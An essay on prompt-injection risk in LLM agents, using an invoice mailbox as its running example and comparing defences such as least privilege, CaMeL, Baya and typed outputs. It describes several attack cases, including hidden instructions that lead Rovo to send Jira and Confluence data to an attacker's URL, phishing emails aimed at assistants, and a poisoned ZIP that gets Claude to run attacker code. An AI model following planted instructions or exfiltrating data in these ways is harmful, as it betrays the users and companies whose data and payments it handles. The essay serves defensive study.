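Rovo is an assistant for Atlassian's workplace software, which includes the task tracker Jira and the document system Confluence. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates an attack on it. The user uploads a guide found online that contains hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as asked. It then adds what it found to the end of the attacker's web address and opens that address without asking for approval.

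Getting data out was much simpler than in the Copilot attacks, because Rovo had a tool for opening web pages and nothing stopped it from opening an address the model had just made up. An administrator could switch off web search for the whole organisation, but the tool for opening the results stayed active and the attack still worked. As with the cache in the Cline case, someone who read the settings would have misjudged what the model could reach.

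Rovo also displays Markdown images, which gives an attacker a second way to get data out. If Atlassian removed only the page-opening tool, data could probably still leave through an image. PromptArmor, a security company, reports finding the same weakness in five other products, including OpenAI's Codex and the email program Superhuman.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian acknowledged the report and opened a case, then sent nothing more for over two months. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published its findings.

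### What is known about criminal use

There is much less evidence that criminals use such methods. In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose messages targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one of these messages. It had a password-protected attachment, which ordinary scanners have trouble inspecting, and gave the recipient the password in the text. It also contained hidden instructions that could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox. The message came from a public-sector domain and showed the same mailbox as sender and recipient, so it looked like internal mail.

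This aim is more modest than EchoLeak's. The attacker only needs a misleading line in a summary to persuade someone to open an email they would have ignored. The assistant doesn't have to find secrets or send anything.

Another of Barracuda's examples is almost exactly the attack that threatens the invoice mailbox. An invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a "priority action" to its summary, asking the employee to change the supplier's payment details. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier records. That helps only if the person checks the new account against something other than the summary, since the attacker has altered the summary.

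Barracuda gave no figure for the size of the campaign, and Mascellino doesn't report that any assistant followed the hidden text or that anyone lost money because of it. Criminals evidently think the method is worth trying, but adding a few hidden lines to a phishing email takes almost no effort, so they might do it even if it rarely worked. Prompt injection may or may not have played a part in the Cline theft.

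### Why nobody can say how common these attacks are

Researchers publish an attack when it works. Ravia says that Copilot retrieved the EchoLeak email for questions on various topics, but not for what share of questions, and PromptArmor describes one successful run. A single success proves that a flaw exists, but a company can't tell from it whether the attack would work nine times in ten or once in a thousand.

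The lack of known victims is hard to interpret for a different reason. If attackers make N attempts, a share s succeed, and someone notices a share d of the successes, the number of known cases is

K = N × s × d

Five known cases could come from 10,000 attempts with a 5% success rate, if victims noticed one success in a hundred, or from ten attempts, if half succeeded and victims noticed every success. Controlled experiments can estimate the success rate for a particular system, but published incident reports give little information about the number of attempts or the share of successes that victims notice.

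There are reasons to think d is low. The EchoLeak attack kept its email out of Copilot's list of sources. A Rovo user who later reopened the chat would find the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the theft. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser contacted only Microsoft, and Microsoft's server contacted the attacker, so a company watching its own network would see nothing unusual. With ReLeak's files and code, the data wouldn't pass through the company's network at all.

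Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers carries some weight, because Microsoft can presumably search its own server logs for requests like the ones the researchers made. Cato's statement that it knows of no ReLeak victims carries less, because a security company may have no way of finding them.

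## Should a system use as few interpreting components as it can?

Since nobody can say how common these attacks are, a company has to design its mailbox without knowing how many hostile invoices to expect. Security engineers often advise using as few interpreting components as possible. The case for this has four premises:

1. Each interpreting component that reads untrusted data adds ways to influence the system.
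2. No known method makes a language model's reading of hostile text reliable.
3. The harm depends on the privileges that this influence can reach.
4. Removing a component removes more risk than it creates elsewhere.

Therefore, a system should use only the interpreting components that its function needs.

The claims about influence, reliability and privileges are mostly correct. The claim about removal is weaker, because a pipeline with fewer components is sometimes easier to attack.

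### Small designs and small privileges

The argument is much older than language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles. Two of them are economy of mechanism, which means keeping a design as small and simple as possible, and least privilege, which means giving each program and user only the privileges their job requires.

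Economy of mechanism matters most for code that protects something, such as a check on who may open a file. If the check lets in the wrong person, normal use won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to find it by examining the code. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* explains that a simpler design is easier to test and validate.

Nobody can examine a language model line by line, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers. A company that replaces four rule-based programs with one model has fewer components but can check less of how the system works. The principle of economy of mechanism would favour the four programs, so it doesn't always recommend using the fewest components.

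Least privilege fits language models better than minimizing the number of interpreting components, because it limits the damage from a mistake whatever its cause. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data. The attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot were failures of confinement.

Administrators apply both principles when they harden a server by uninstalling software and switching off services it doesn't use. Switching off an unused print service, for example, removes a way to attack the server, and no other program has to take over its work. The mailbox is a harder case because each of its models does a job that something else would have to do if the model were removed.

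### Chromium's Rule of 2

Browsers face a similar problem to the mailbox, since almost everything they open comes from strangers. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for the open-source project behind Google Chrome, tells developers to combine no more than two of the following:

- untrustworthy inputs
- an unsafe implementation language, such as C or C++, in which a programming mistake can corrupt the computer's memory
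- high privilege

Chrome's security team generally rejects new features that combine all three. The rule dates from 2019, when all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical bugs were obviously due to memory corruption.

Chromium's explanation supports the premise that interpretation adds risk. When code branches on the values it reads, an attacker has a better chance of influencing what runs next. A function that does the same arithmetic on any input, such as the SHA-256 hash, is more likely to be free of vulnerabilities.

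A language model looks fairly safe by that test, since it does much the same arithmetic on every invoice. But a hostile sentence changes the model's answer without corrupting any memory. Chromium's rule is mainly about memory bugs and isn't meant to prevent this kind of failure. It does include a warning that safely decoded data can still be hostile, such as a file path that points outside its permitted folder. A false bank account number in a correctly parsed invoice is the same sort of problem.

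Willison, in *Chromium Docs*, notes that the rule resembles the three conditions for data theft that he had described for language models. A browser developer can switch from C++ to a memory-safe language such as Rust and keep both the untrusted input and the high privilege. But if "language model" replaces "unsafe language" in the rule, there is no safe version to switch to, so the company must either control who writes the input or reduce what the model can do. Chromium's *Security rules* now list separate guidelines for large models in Chrome.

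Developers often satisfy the rule by adding a component, and it doesn't require them to use fewer. The PNG format, for instance, is complicated, and the C code that reads it has had memory bugs. Chromium can decode a PNG in a separate process with few privileges and pass on only the pixels, their dimensions and some simple metadata. If a hostile image takes over the decoder, the privileged process still receives only data in this simple format.

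The Chromium project acknowledges that the rule has stopped developers from shipping some features, because starting another process would have used too many resources. Some old code still breaks the rule, including the process that handles network traffic on Windows.

### When an extra stage helps the defender

More components mean more ways to influence a system, as Manadhata and Wing's proof about attack surfaces implies, but they don't always mean more successful attacks. Suppose a false invoice must get past the search, the reranker and the generator, with chances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If each figure is the chance of passing that stage after passing the earlier ones, the attack succeeds with probability

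0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

Removing the reranker would raise this to 40%, provided the other figures stay the same.

Other attacks need only one weak component. Suppose four programs open each attachment, and a hostile file has a 5% chance of exploiting each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁴ ≈ 0.19

Here, removing a program lowers the total to about 14%.

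| Attack on the mailbox | What has to fail | Effect of removing one component |
|---|---|---|
| A false account number in an answer | The search, the reranker and the generator | Can help the attacker |
| A file that exploits a software bug | Any one program that opens the file | Helps the company |
| Theft of data already in the prompt | Any one way out, such as an image or a link | Helps the company if it removes a way out |

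Many real attacks have both structures. In ReLeak, an email had to pass Microsoft's classifiers, get retrieved and influence Copilot, but then any of three routes could carry the data out. If the email had a 24% chance of getting that far and each route worked half the time, independently, the attack would succeed 21% of the time. Closing one route would lower this to 18%. Removing an earlier stage that stopped half the emails would instead raise it from 21% to 42%.

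Both calculations make the strong assumption that failures are independent. If 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 came from separate tests of each stage, the combined rate could be anywhere from zero to 50%. It would be close to 50% if the text that fooled the generator usually fooled the other stages too, and an attacker who knows about all three would aim for this. For the four programs, the total could range from 5%, if they all failed on the same files, to 20%, if no file exploited more than one.

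A stage can also change how likely an attack is to succeed at the next stage. In the product-search experiments, a reranker moved hostile text to positions where the generator was more likely to act on it, so adding the reranker helped the attacker overall.

A screening model can belong to both structures, because it filters out some hostile invoices but also runs on software that has bugs. Suppose it halves an attack's success rate from 48% to 24% but gives attackers a separate 5% chance of taking over the system. The attacker's overall chance of success is then about 28%, so the screen is worth having. If the original rate were only 2%, the same screen would raise the overall chance to about 6%. A screen in a pipeline that is already fairly safe therefore needs very low privileges, because otherwise it may become the easiest component to exploit.

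### How well the newest models resist injection

Leading models now resist prompt injection much better than they did a year ago. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models as agents doing long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its attacks are designed to steal data, install ransomware or make other unauthorised changes.

| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
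| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

Every published rate is a multiple of 1/210, so PromptArmor probably ran 42 cases five times on each model. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon failed five times, and the rates describe single attempts. The first 21 models tested averaged 34.9%. A newer model is not always safer, since Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, at 31.4%.

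PromptArmor sells security products and designed the attacks to work on leading models. Developers report lower failure rates in their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded 97% accuracy on several indirect injection benchmarks, whereas it failed a third of the time in PromptArmor's test. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect injection is the relevant kind for the mailbox, and its 2.87% failure rate is almost 300 times the 0.01% rate for direct injection.

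The attacker's skill affects these figures as much as the model does. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections and had it attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios that human testers had also tried. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Some of that improvement may be specific to GPT-Red's style of attack.

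A model can also score well by refusing to do much. OpenAI notes that a model that does less is harder to attack, and reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not decline. A company can use the same effect deliberately by giving a model a narrower job.

### A zero that became 60–80%

Anthropic's Boris Cherny argues that layers of defence nearly solve the problem. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes him saying that attack success falls to about zero when Claude Opus 5 runs with injection probes and Auto Mode. Auto Mode is a setting in the coding tool Claude Code that checks the model's actions automatically instead of asking the user to approve them.

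Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. Then in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample.

Rehberger's attack began when a user asked Claude to summarise a web page:

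1. The server refused Claude's normal request, so Claude tried again with a command-line tool and received a ZIP file.
2. Claude unpacked the file and refused to run the unknown program inside.
3. It wrote a small script of its own and ran it in the unpacked folder.
4. The folder contained a file with the same name as a standard software component. Claude's script loaded that file, which ran the attacker's code.

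Claude never followed a hostile instruction. In Rehberger's words, "An attack does not tell the model what to do." A model could therefore score perfectly at ignoring injected commands and still be unsafe with untrusted files.

Zero successes in 720 runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs covered only 72 different scenarios. If those were a random sample of possible attacks, up to about 4% of possible attacks could still work. An inventive attacker doesn't choose at random, so even that limit may not apply. The same caution applies to The Decoder's report of no successful attacks in 129 scenarios against Opus 5 as a browser agent.

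### What a low rate means for a persistent supplier

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% failure rate applies independently to each invoice, a malicious supplier has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in ten invoices and a 91% chance in a hundred. At the other extreme, the model might always fail in 2.4% of situations and never in the rest. A supplier outside those situations could then send a hundred invoices without success.

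Measured results fall between these extremes, as the earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.5 did. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model operated a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A company's choice of environment may matter more than a small difference between models.

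The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 tries, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 10% of runs.

Criminals can target many companies instead of repeatedly trying one. If they send one invoice to each of 1,000 companies, and 2.4% of the attacks succeed on average, they can expect 24 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. A success rate that seems tolerable to one accounts department can still make the crime profitable.

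So the premise about reliability is true if "reliable" means a company can count on the model to withstand a determined attacker. Some models are still much worse than others, since the rates in PromptArmor's test differ by a factor of almost 40. Ordinary code has no general guarantee either, as the Apache Tika flaw showed. But a developer can usually fix a known bug in code, whereas a model trained against one injection may still be vulnerable to a reworded version.

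### One model that can pay, five that can't

Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Counting a system's interpreting components does not capture this difference.

Suppose the mailbox has five small models that only return labels or scores. A hostile invoice fools each of them 10% of the time, and each mistake costs $100 in delays. A sixth model can make payments. It fails only 1% of the time, but a failure costs $50,000. The expected losses per hostile invoice are

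5 × 0.10 × $100 = $50

1 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $500

Removing all five small models would save at most $50. Limiting payments to $5,000 would save $450 without removing anything.

OpenAI's GPT-Red experiment included a live example of such a limit, in an attack on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cancel another customer's order, offer a newly ordered item worth over $100 for 50 cents, and cut the price of an expensive item already in stock to 50 cents, the lowest price the system allowed. A higher minimum price would have reduced the loss even if the agent had been just as easy to fool.

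A component's privileges may also affect how often attackers target it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) notes that the more a browser agent can do, the more valuable a target it becomes. An agent that can make payments is therefore likely to attract better attacks than a classifier that only sorts mail.

However, the premise about privileges holds only if a component's "reach" includes every program and person that acts on its output, and that reach is easy to underestimate. The five small models cause only delays if no later program relies on a label such as "already verified". A generator that can only write text has no access to the bank, but an employee who does have access may believe its answer and act on it.

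### Where the reading goes when a company removes a model

The classifier in the mailbox interprets hostile text, so a company trying to minimise components might remove it and send every message straight to the generator. The generator would then read messages that the classifier used to divert to a harmless queue. In general, removing component i reduces the expected loss only if

pᵢ × hᵢ > Σⱼ (p′ⱼ − pⱼ) × hⱼ

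Here pᵢ is the chance that a hostile message makes component i fail, and hᵢ is the resulting harm. On the right, pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the chances that each remaining component j fails before and after the removal.

Suppose the classifier diverts three quarters of hostile messages, and the generator can make payments, with the same failure rate and cost as above. Removing the classifier saves 0.10 × $100 = $10 per hostile message but raises the generator's chance of failure from 0.25% to 1%, which adds $375. The smaller pipeline is much worse because the model with the most power now reads every hostile message. In Chromium, by contrast, the PNG decoder does the risky reading with few privileges.

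The result changes if the generator can only draft entries and a person checks them properly, or if attackers can easily get past the classifier. It also changes if the component needs no replacement. A company whose suppliers never send video can remove its video decoder, which eliminates all the risk from that decoder. Similarly, Cline's triage job didn't need its shell to label issues.

When a company removes a model, the work may go to an employee. An employee who reads invoices is also an interpreting component, often with access to email, shared files and the payment system. People fall for false invoices too, and may check the hundredth invoice of the day less closely than the first. But an employee can phone the supplier to confirm a new account number, and hidden white text has no effect on someone reading a printed page.

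Systems don't always keep asking people to approve each step. Saltzer and Schroeder call a rule that someone must follow before getting access a "prescript", and following it gives that person a chance to judge whether the access is needed. Claude Code's approval prompts worked roughly this way, but since mid-August 2026 the default has been Auto Mode's automatic check, which moves the job of judging the model's actions from a person back to software.

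If a company disconnects its mailbox from the generator, employees may also turn to another model that the company didn't plan for. For example, an employee with 60 invoices to enter might paste them into a chat assistant. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 resists injections in web pages and tools better than its predecessor, but is worse with hostile text that staff paste in. It makes sense for a model to treat a user's message as a request, so it may give an invoice's text more authority when a user pastes it in than when it arrives through the mailbox. The company would have removed a component from its design but made reading invoices riskier.

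### What to minimise instead

The 1975 principles still give good advice here, but it is better to minimise the harm that a stranger's text can cause through the components that interpret it than to minimise the number of those components. That harm includes the components' effects on later programs and people. The company should therefore start by restricting the generator's access to payments and supplier records, even if the mailbox keeps all five models.

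A system should still leave out any component that does no necessary work. This can be a demanding test, because people tend to describe a function in terms of the software they already have. Reading scanned invoices in hundreds of layouts probably does need a model, but telling an employee which bank account a supplier uses may only require looking up a record that suppliers can't edit, without searching any invoices.

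Screening models are the hardest components to judge. People who favour layers of defence expect the screen to catch enough of the invoices that fool the generator to justify the extra software, while people who favour fewer components expect a capable attacker to write one invoice that gets past both. The answer depends on how often the same text fools both models, which can't be measured by testing each model alone.

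## How can a model be taken out of the path of untrusted data, or given less power there?

The company can look up a bank account in a protected record without a model. Finding every invoice that complains about late payment seems to require interpreting language, but the company can still keep the model away from the invoices by having it only write a program that processes them. When a model has to read the invoices, the company can limit what happens to its output.

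### Using a model once to write the code

Semantic operators normally run a model on every row of a table. *From Interpretation to Compilation* (Dong and Wang, 2026) proposes calling the model once, to write an ordinary Python function from a description of the operation and the names of the table's columns. The function then runs on every row without calling the model again.

The main example is a filter for beginner-friendly machine learning courses. The generated function joins each course's title and subject, checks whether the result contains a term such as "Machine Learning", "Deep Learning", "ML" or "AI", and requires "beginner" in the difficulty column. Unlike a model, this function is short enough to check by reading. A careful reader would notice that it wrongly accepts a beginner's course on HTML, because "HTML" contains "ML".

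Dong and Wang compared such functions with the usual row-by-row method on 100 different filters. The two methods agreed on 91% of rows. The row-by-row method took an average of 130 seconds per query, while writing the function took 28 seconds and running it took about a thousandth of a second. In Palimpzest, an existing engine for semantic operators, generated filters made 133 times fewer model calls, cost a sixteenth as much, and agreed with the engine's answers on 97% of rows. The savings grow with the size of the table, since the number of model calls stays at one.

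These figures measure agreement with the same model's row-by-row answers, which may themselves be wrong. Dong and Wang also ran ten film queries with known correct answers. Where they could score the results, the generated code averaged 98% accuracy and the row-by-row method 81%. The row-by-row method scored lower mainly because the model did badly at matching pairs of rows. Dong and Wang expect code to do worse on operations that call for open-ended judgement or knowledge of the world.

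The study measured speed, cost and quality, not security, but the method should help against injection. A supplier can't change a function that the model wrote before the invoice arrived, and the function treats any command in the invoice as ordinary text. A malicious invoice also affects only its own result, whereas in a shared prompt it could affect the results for other invoices.

The supplier can still choose words that the function handles badly. If the function looks for "bank details" and "new account", it will miss an invoice that asks for payment to "our updated remittance coordinates". It will keep missing invoices that use that phrase until someone notices and adds it to the list.

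Hostile data can still reach the model through the prompt that produces the code. For operations that match rows from two tables, Dong and Wang showed the model several real rows from each to help it choose the right columns. If a supplier wrote one of those rows, the text in it could influence a function that runs on everyone's invoices. With ten sample rows chosen at random, the chance of including at least one hostile row is about 1% if one row in a thousand is hostile, and about 10% if one in a hundred is. The company can avoid the problem by inventing the sample rows or taking them from records that suppliers can't edit.

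### Baya: writing the whole program before opening a page

An ordinary web agent reads a page, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, so text on any page can influence its next action. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, describe an agent called Baya that decides on its actions in advance:

1. Developers prepare a list of trusted functions for each website, such as searching for a product or posting a comment.
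2. A model receives the user's request and the descriptions of these functions. It writes a program and tests it on made-up responses, without access to the live site.
3. A separate process runs the program on the live site.
4. If the program fails, the model receives a restricted error message and may revise the program, up to three times.

Text on a page can fill in a value or determine which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add an action.

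Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks on four test websites, averaged over three models. An agent that chose its actions step by step completed 66.7% with the same functions and a browser, and 55.1% with only a browser. Restricting the agent didn't reduce its overall success, perhaps because code works well for the repetitive parts of these tasks, such as going through every page of a list. Baya took nearly four times as long as the step-by-step agent with the same functions, and cost about twice as much.

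Chow and colleagues ran 84 attack cases with three models, and Baya never took a step towards the attacker's goal. They compare this with rates of 16.2% and 25.5% for the two step-by-step agents. Those rates count any step towards the attacker's goal, and very few of the attacks reached it. None did in eleven of the twelve combinations of agent, model and website, and two out of 36 (5.6%) did in the other. The test is therefore better evidence that Baya ignores injected commands than that it prevents many completed attacks.

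Baya's programs can call a model while they run, for example to summarise reviews, but only 13 of 627 programs contained such a call, and 11 executed it. That model had no tools and could only return a value to the program.

The approach excludes tasks whose steps depend on what someone else has written. Chow and colleagues give the example of a request to find an email from the user's boss and do whatever it says. An earlier analysis found no such tasks in the benchmark they used, but they probably do occur in an accounts department.

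Error messages also need care, because Baya's guarantee assumes that they never repeat text from the website. If the mailbox's software returned an error like "no supplier named" followed by the name on the invoice, the supplier could put a sentence in the name field and it would reach the model that writes the program. Chow and colleagues treat a function that does this as a broken part of the trusted system. Developers would have to check every error message for this problem, and they commonly include the unrecognised value because it makes faults easier to find.

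### CaMeL on the invoice mailbox

Most programs for the mailbox have to call a model to find the total on an invoice, because invoices arrive in hundreds of layouts. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, allows such calls and tracks what happens to the results. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" proposal, in which one model plans and uses tools while a second, without tools, reads untrusted text (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

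Suppose an employee asks the system to draft a payment for the toner supplier's latest invoice. The planning model receives this request and a description of the available tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, something like this:

```
invoice = get_latest_invoice("toner supplier")
total = ask_reader("Find the total", invoice, number)
account = get_supplier_record("toner supplier").bank_account
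draft_payment(account, total)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It fetches the invoice and passes its text to the reading model, which returns a number. If the invoice contains an instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger, the reading model may well try to follow it, but it has no email tool. The planning model never receives the instruction, so the instruction can't cause it to add a line to the program.

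The interpreter also attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The label passes to anything computed from that value. Here `total` carries the label "from an invoice", while `account` comes from a record that suppliers can't edit. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules. This payment would satisfy a rule that the receiving account must come from a trusted source.

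The labels fix a weakness in Willison's original proposal. Suppose the employee had asked for payment to the account printed on the invoice. The plan would be legitimate, but the reading model would supply the account number, and the supplier's text could make it return a different one. Without labels, the system would draft the payment anyway. With them, CaMeL's interpreter would detect that the number came from an invoice and either block the payment or ask the employee.

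Someone has to write those rules and keep them up to date. CaMeL's developers list this as a limitation and warn that users who get too many approval requests may start approving them all. Willison calls the design the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't rely on adding more AI, but he is nervous about asking ordinary users to think about security policies.

### Tests of CaMeL and its successors

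CaMeL's developers say that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while some of the data contains injected instructions. Later tests broadly support this claim. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on CaMeL and a similar defence, DRIFT, had success rates of zero to 6.4% across five models.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that the guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their example, a coordinating agent gets job applicants' details from a database agent and asks a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The first two agents treat the retrieved text as data. But the coordinating agent puts the summary into its message to the notification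 agent, which treats the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent's planning model reads the planted instruction and adds an email to the plan.

Their fix sends the instruction and the data to the second agent separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the second agent's planning model never receives the data. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models.

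| Arrangement | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with separate instructions and data | 0.0% |

Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all the successful attacks in the first row. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so CaMeL could not improve its resistance on this benchmark. A structural defence should matter more against attackers who adapt to the model, but the benchmark can't test this because its attacks are fixed. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about labels, so their results don't show how well it can stop attacks that only change a value.

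On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the need for an extra step became clear only after the program had fetched some data, when it was too late to change the plan. Separating instructions from data lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average. CaMeL's programs also take longer to write than ordinary tool calls, and *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or change the prompt.

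Two other successors change how the plan works. CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so a program can run for some time before a rule stops it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it starts. It turns the program into a diagram of possible states and uses a standard verification tool to look for a path that breaks a rule. For the mailbox, a rule might require a person's approval before any payment. If the tool finds a path that skips approval, it rejects the plan and describes the path to the planning model, which tries again. The diagram simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

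*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click through programs on a screen, as Microsoft's Payables Agent does in Business Central. The planning model can't look at the screen, so it has to anticipate what might appear and write a branch for each possibility. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. Leading models kept at most 57% of their normal performance.

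Planning for so many possibilities gives an attacker more branches to exploit. A web-browsing plan usually includes a step that closes any cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. The agent's own plan allowed this branch. The researchers call the attack "branch steering", and they found no way to rule it out, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

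### Smaller jobs and fixed answers

CaMeL tries to support almost any request. A company can get similar protection with a simpler system if it gives the model a narrower job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. All six follow the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action after an agent has read it. The table applies the six patterns to the mailbox.

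| Pattern | Use in the mailbox | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | A model turns an employee's request into one of a few fixed commands and never receives the results | Nothing through an invoice, which the model doesn't read |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads any invoice | Change the details of those actions, such as the wording of an email |
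| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each file and gives a short, fixed kind of answer | Change the answer about its own file |
| Dual LLM | One model uses tools, and another reads the invoices | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system turns an employee's request into a database query, then deletes the request before a model writes the answer | Influence the query, if the employee pasted it into the request |

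One of the paper's examples is an agent that looks through many files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In the map-reduce version, a separate model call for each file outputs only yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to accounts by fooling that call, but could have done the same by writing a real invoice.

A model limited to a fixed list of actions can still do damage, even if each action looks harmless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injected instruction could make it find confidential files and move them to a public folder. Similarly, an email assistant that may only reply to the sender could be made to hide private information in the reply as invisible characters.

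The yes-or-no answer in the map-reduce example is a simple typed output. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a model that reads untrusted text can pass four types of answer to a model with tools: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, and a choice from a list the developer wrote in advance. None of these can express a new command. The design also limits the length of lists of answers, because a long enough series of numbers could spell out a sentence.

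Their shopping agent shows how this works when the decision depends on the text. The reading model turns each customer review into two numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The agent with the tools chooses a product from these numbers and never reads a review. The success rate of prompt injection fell to zero in all three agents they built this way.

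Some of the mailbox's models already work like this, since the classifier returns only a label and the reranker only a score. The company could do the same for the supplier's name by having the reading model choose from the list of existing suppliers instead of copying the name from the page. A person would then have to handle new suppliers, as is already the case in Microsoft's product.

A typed answer can still be wrong. A dishonest seller can write a glowing review that earns ten out of ten, and the experiments on Jev found that outsiders could often change a decision when the model returned only that decision. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading input from their definition of prompt injection, so the zero they report doesn't cover such cases.

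### Letting the author of the text set the privileges

With these designs, the company still has to decide how much power each model should have. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person is allowed to do. He credits this rule to an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

A supplier may submit invoices and perhaps check the status of its own, so a generator that has read the toner supplier's invoice could do only those things. The rule would have prevented several of the attacks on deployed products. A stranger who opens a GitHub issue has no right to run commands on Cline's servers, so a model reading the issue wouldn't have had that right either. Copilot would have lost access to an employee's private files as soon as it read the EchoLeak email.

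Applied strictly, the rule is demanding. If a prompt contains text from several people, the model should be able to do only what all of them may do:

A(model) = A(employee) ∩ A(supplier 1) ∩ A(supplier 2) ∩ …

Here A is the set of permitted actions, and ∩ keeps only the actions that the sets have in common. Suppose an employee asks which of two toner suppliers is cheaper. Neither supplier may see the other's prices, so the company shouldn't put both invoices in one prompt. It could instead make two separate calls that each return a price, and compare the prices with ordinary code. But an employee who wants a summary of last month's correspondence with twenty suppliers is asking the model to combine their messages, which the rule forbids.

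The rule also requires the company to know who originally wrote each piece of text, even after it has moved into a colleague's report. The self-copying instructions in Copilot for Word moved between documents in this way.

### Composable Trust: proof for actions, measurement for answers

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) ranks the sources of mixed text. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, stored documents, and text from the web. Anything computed from several sources takes the lowest rank among them, so supplier text keeps its low rank when someone copies it into a report, provided the copying happens inside the system. Ordinary code, called the monitor, chooses the operation based on the highest-ranked source and allows an action only if the inputs that control it rank high enough.

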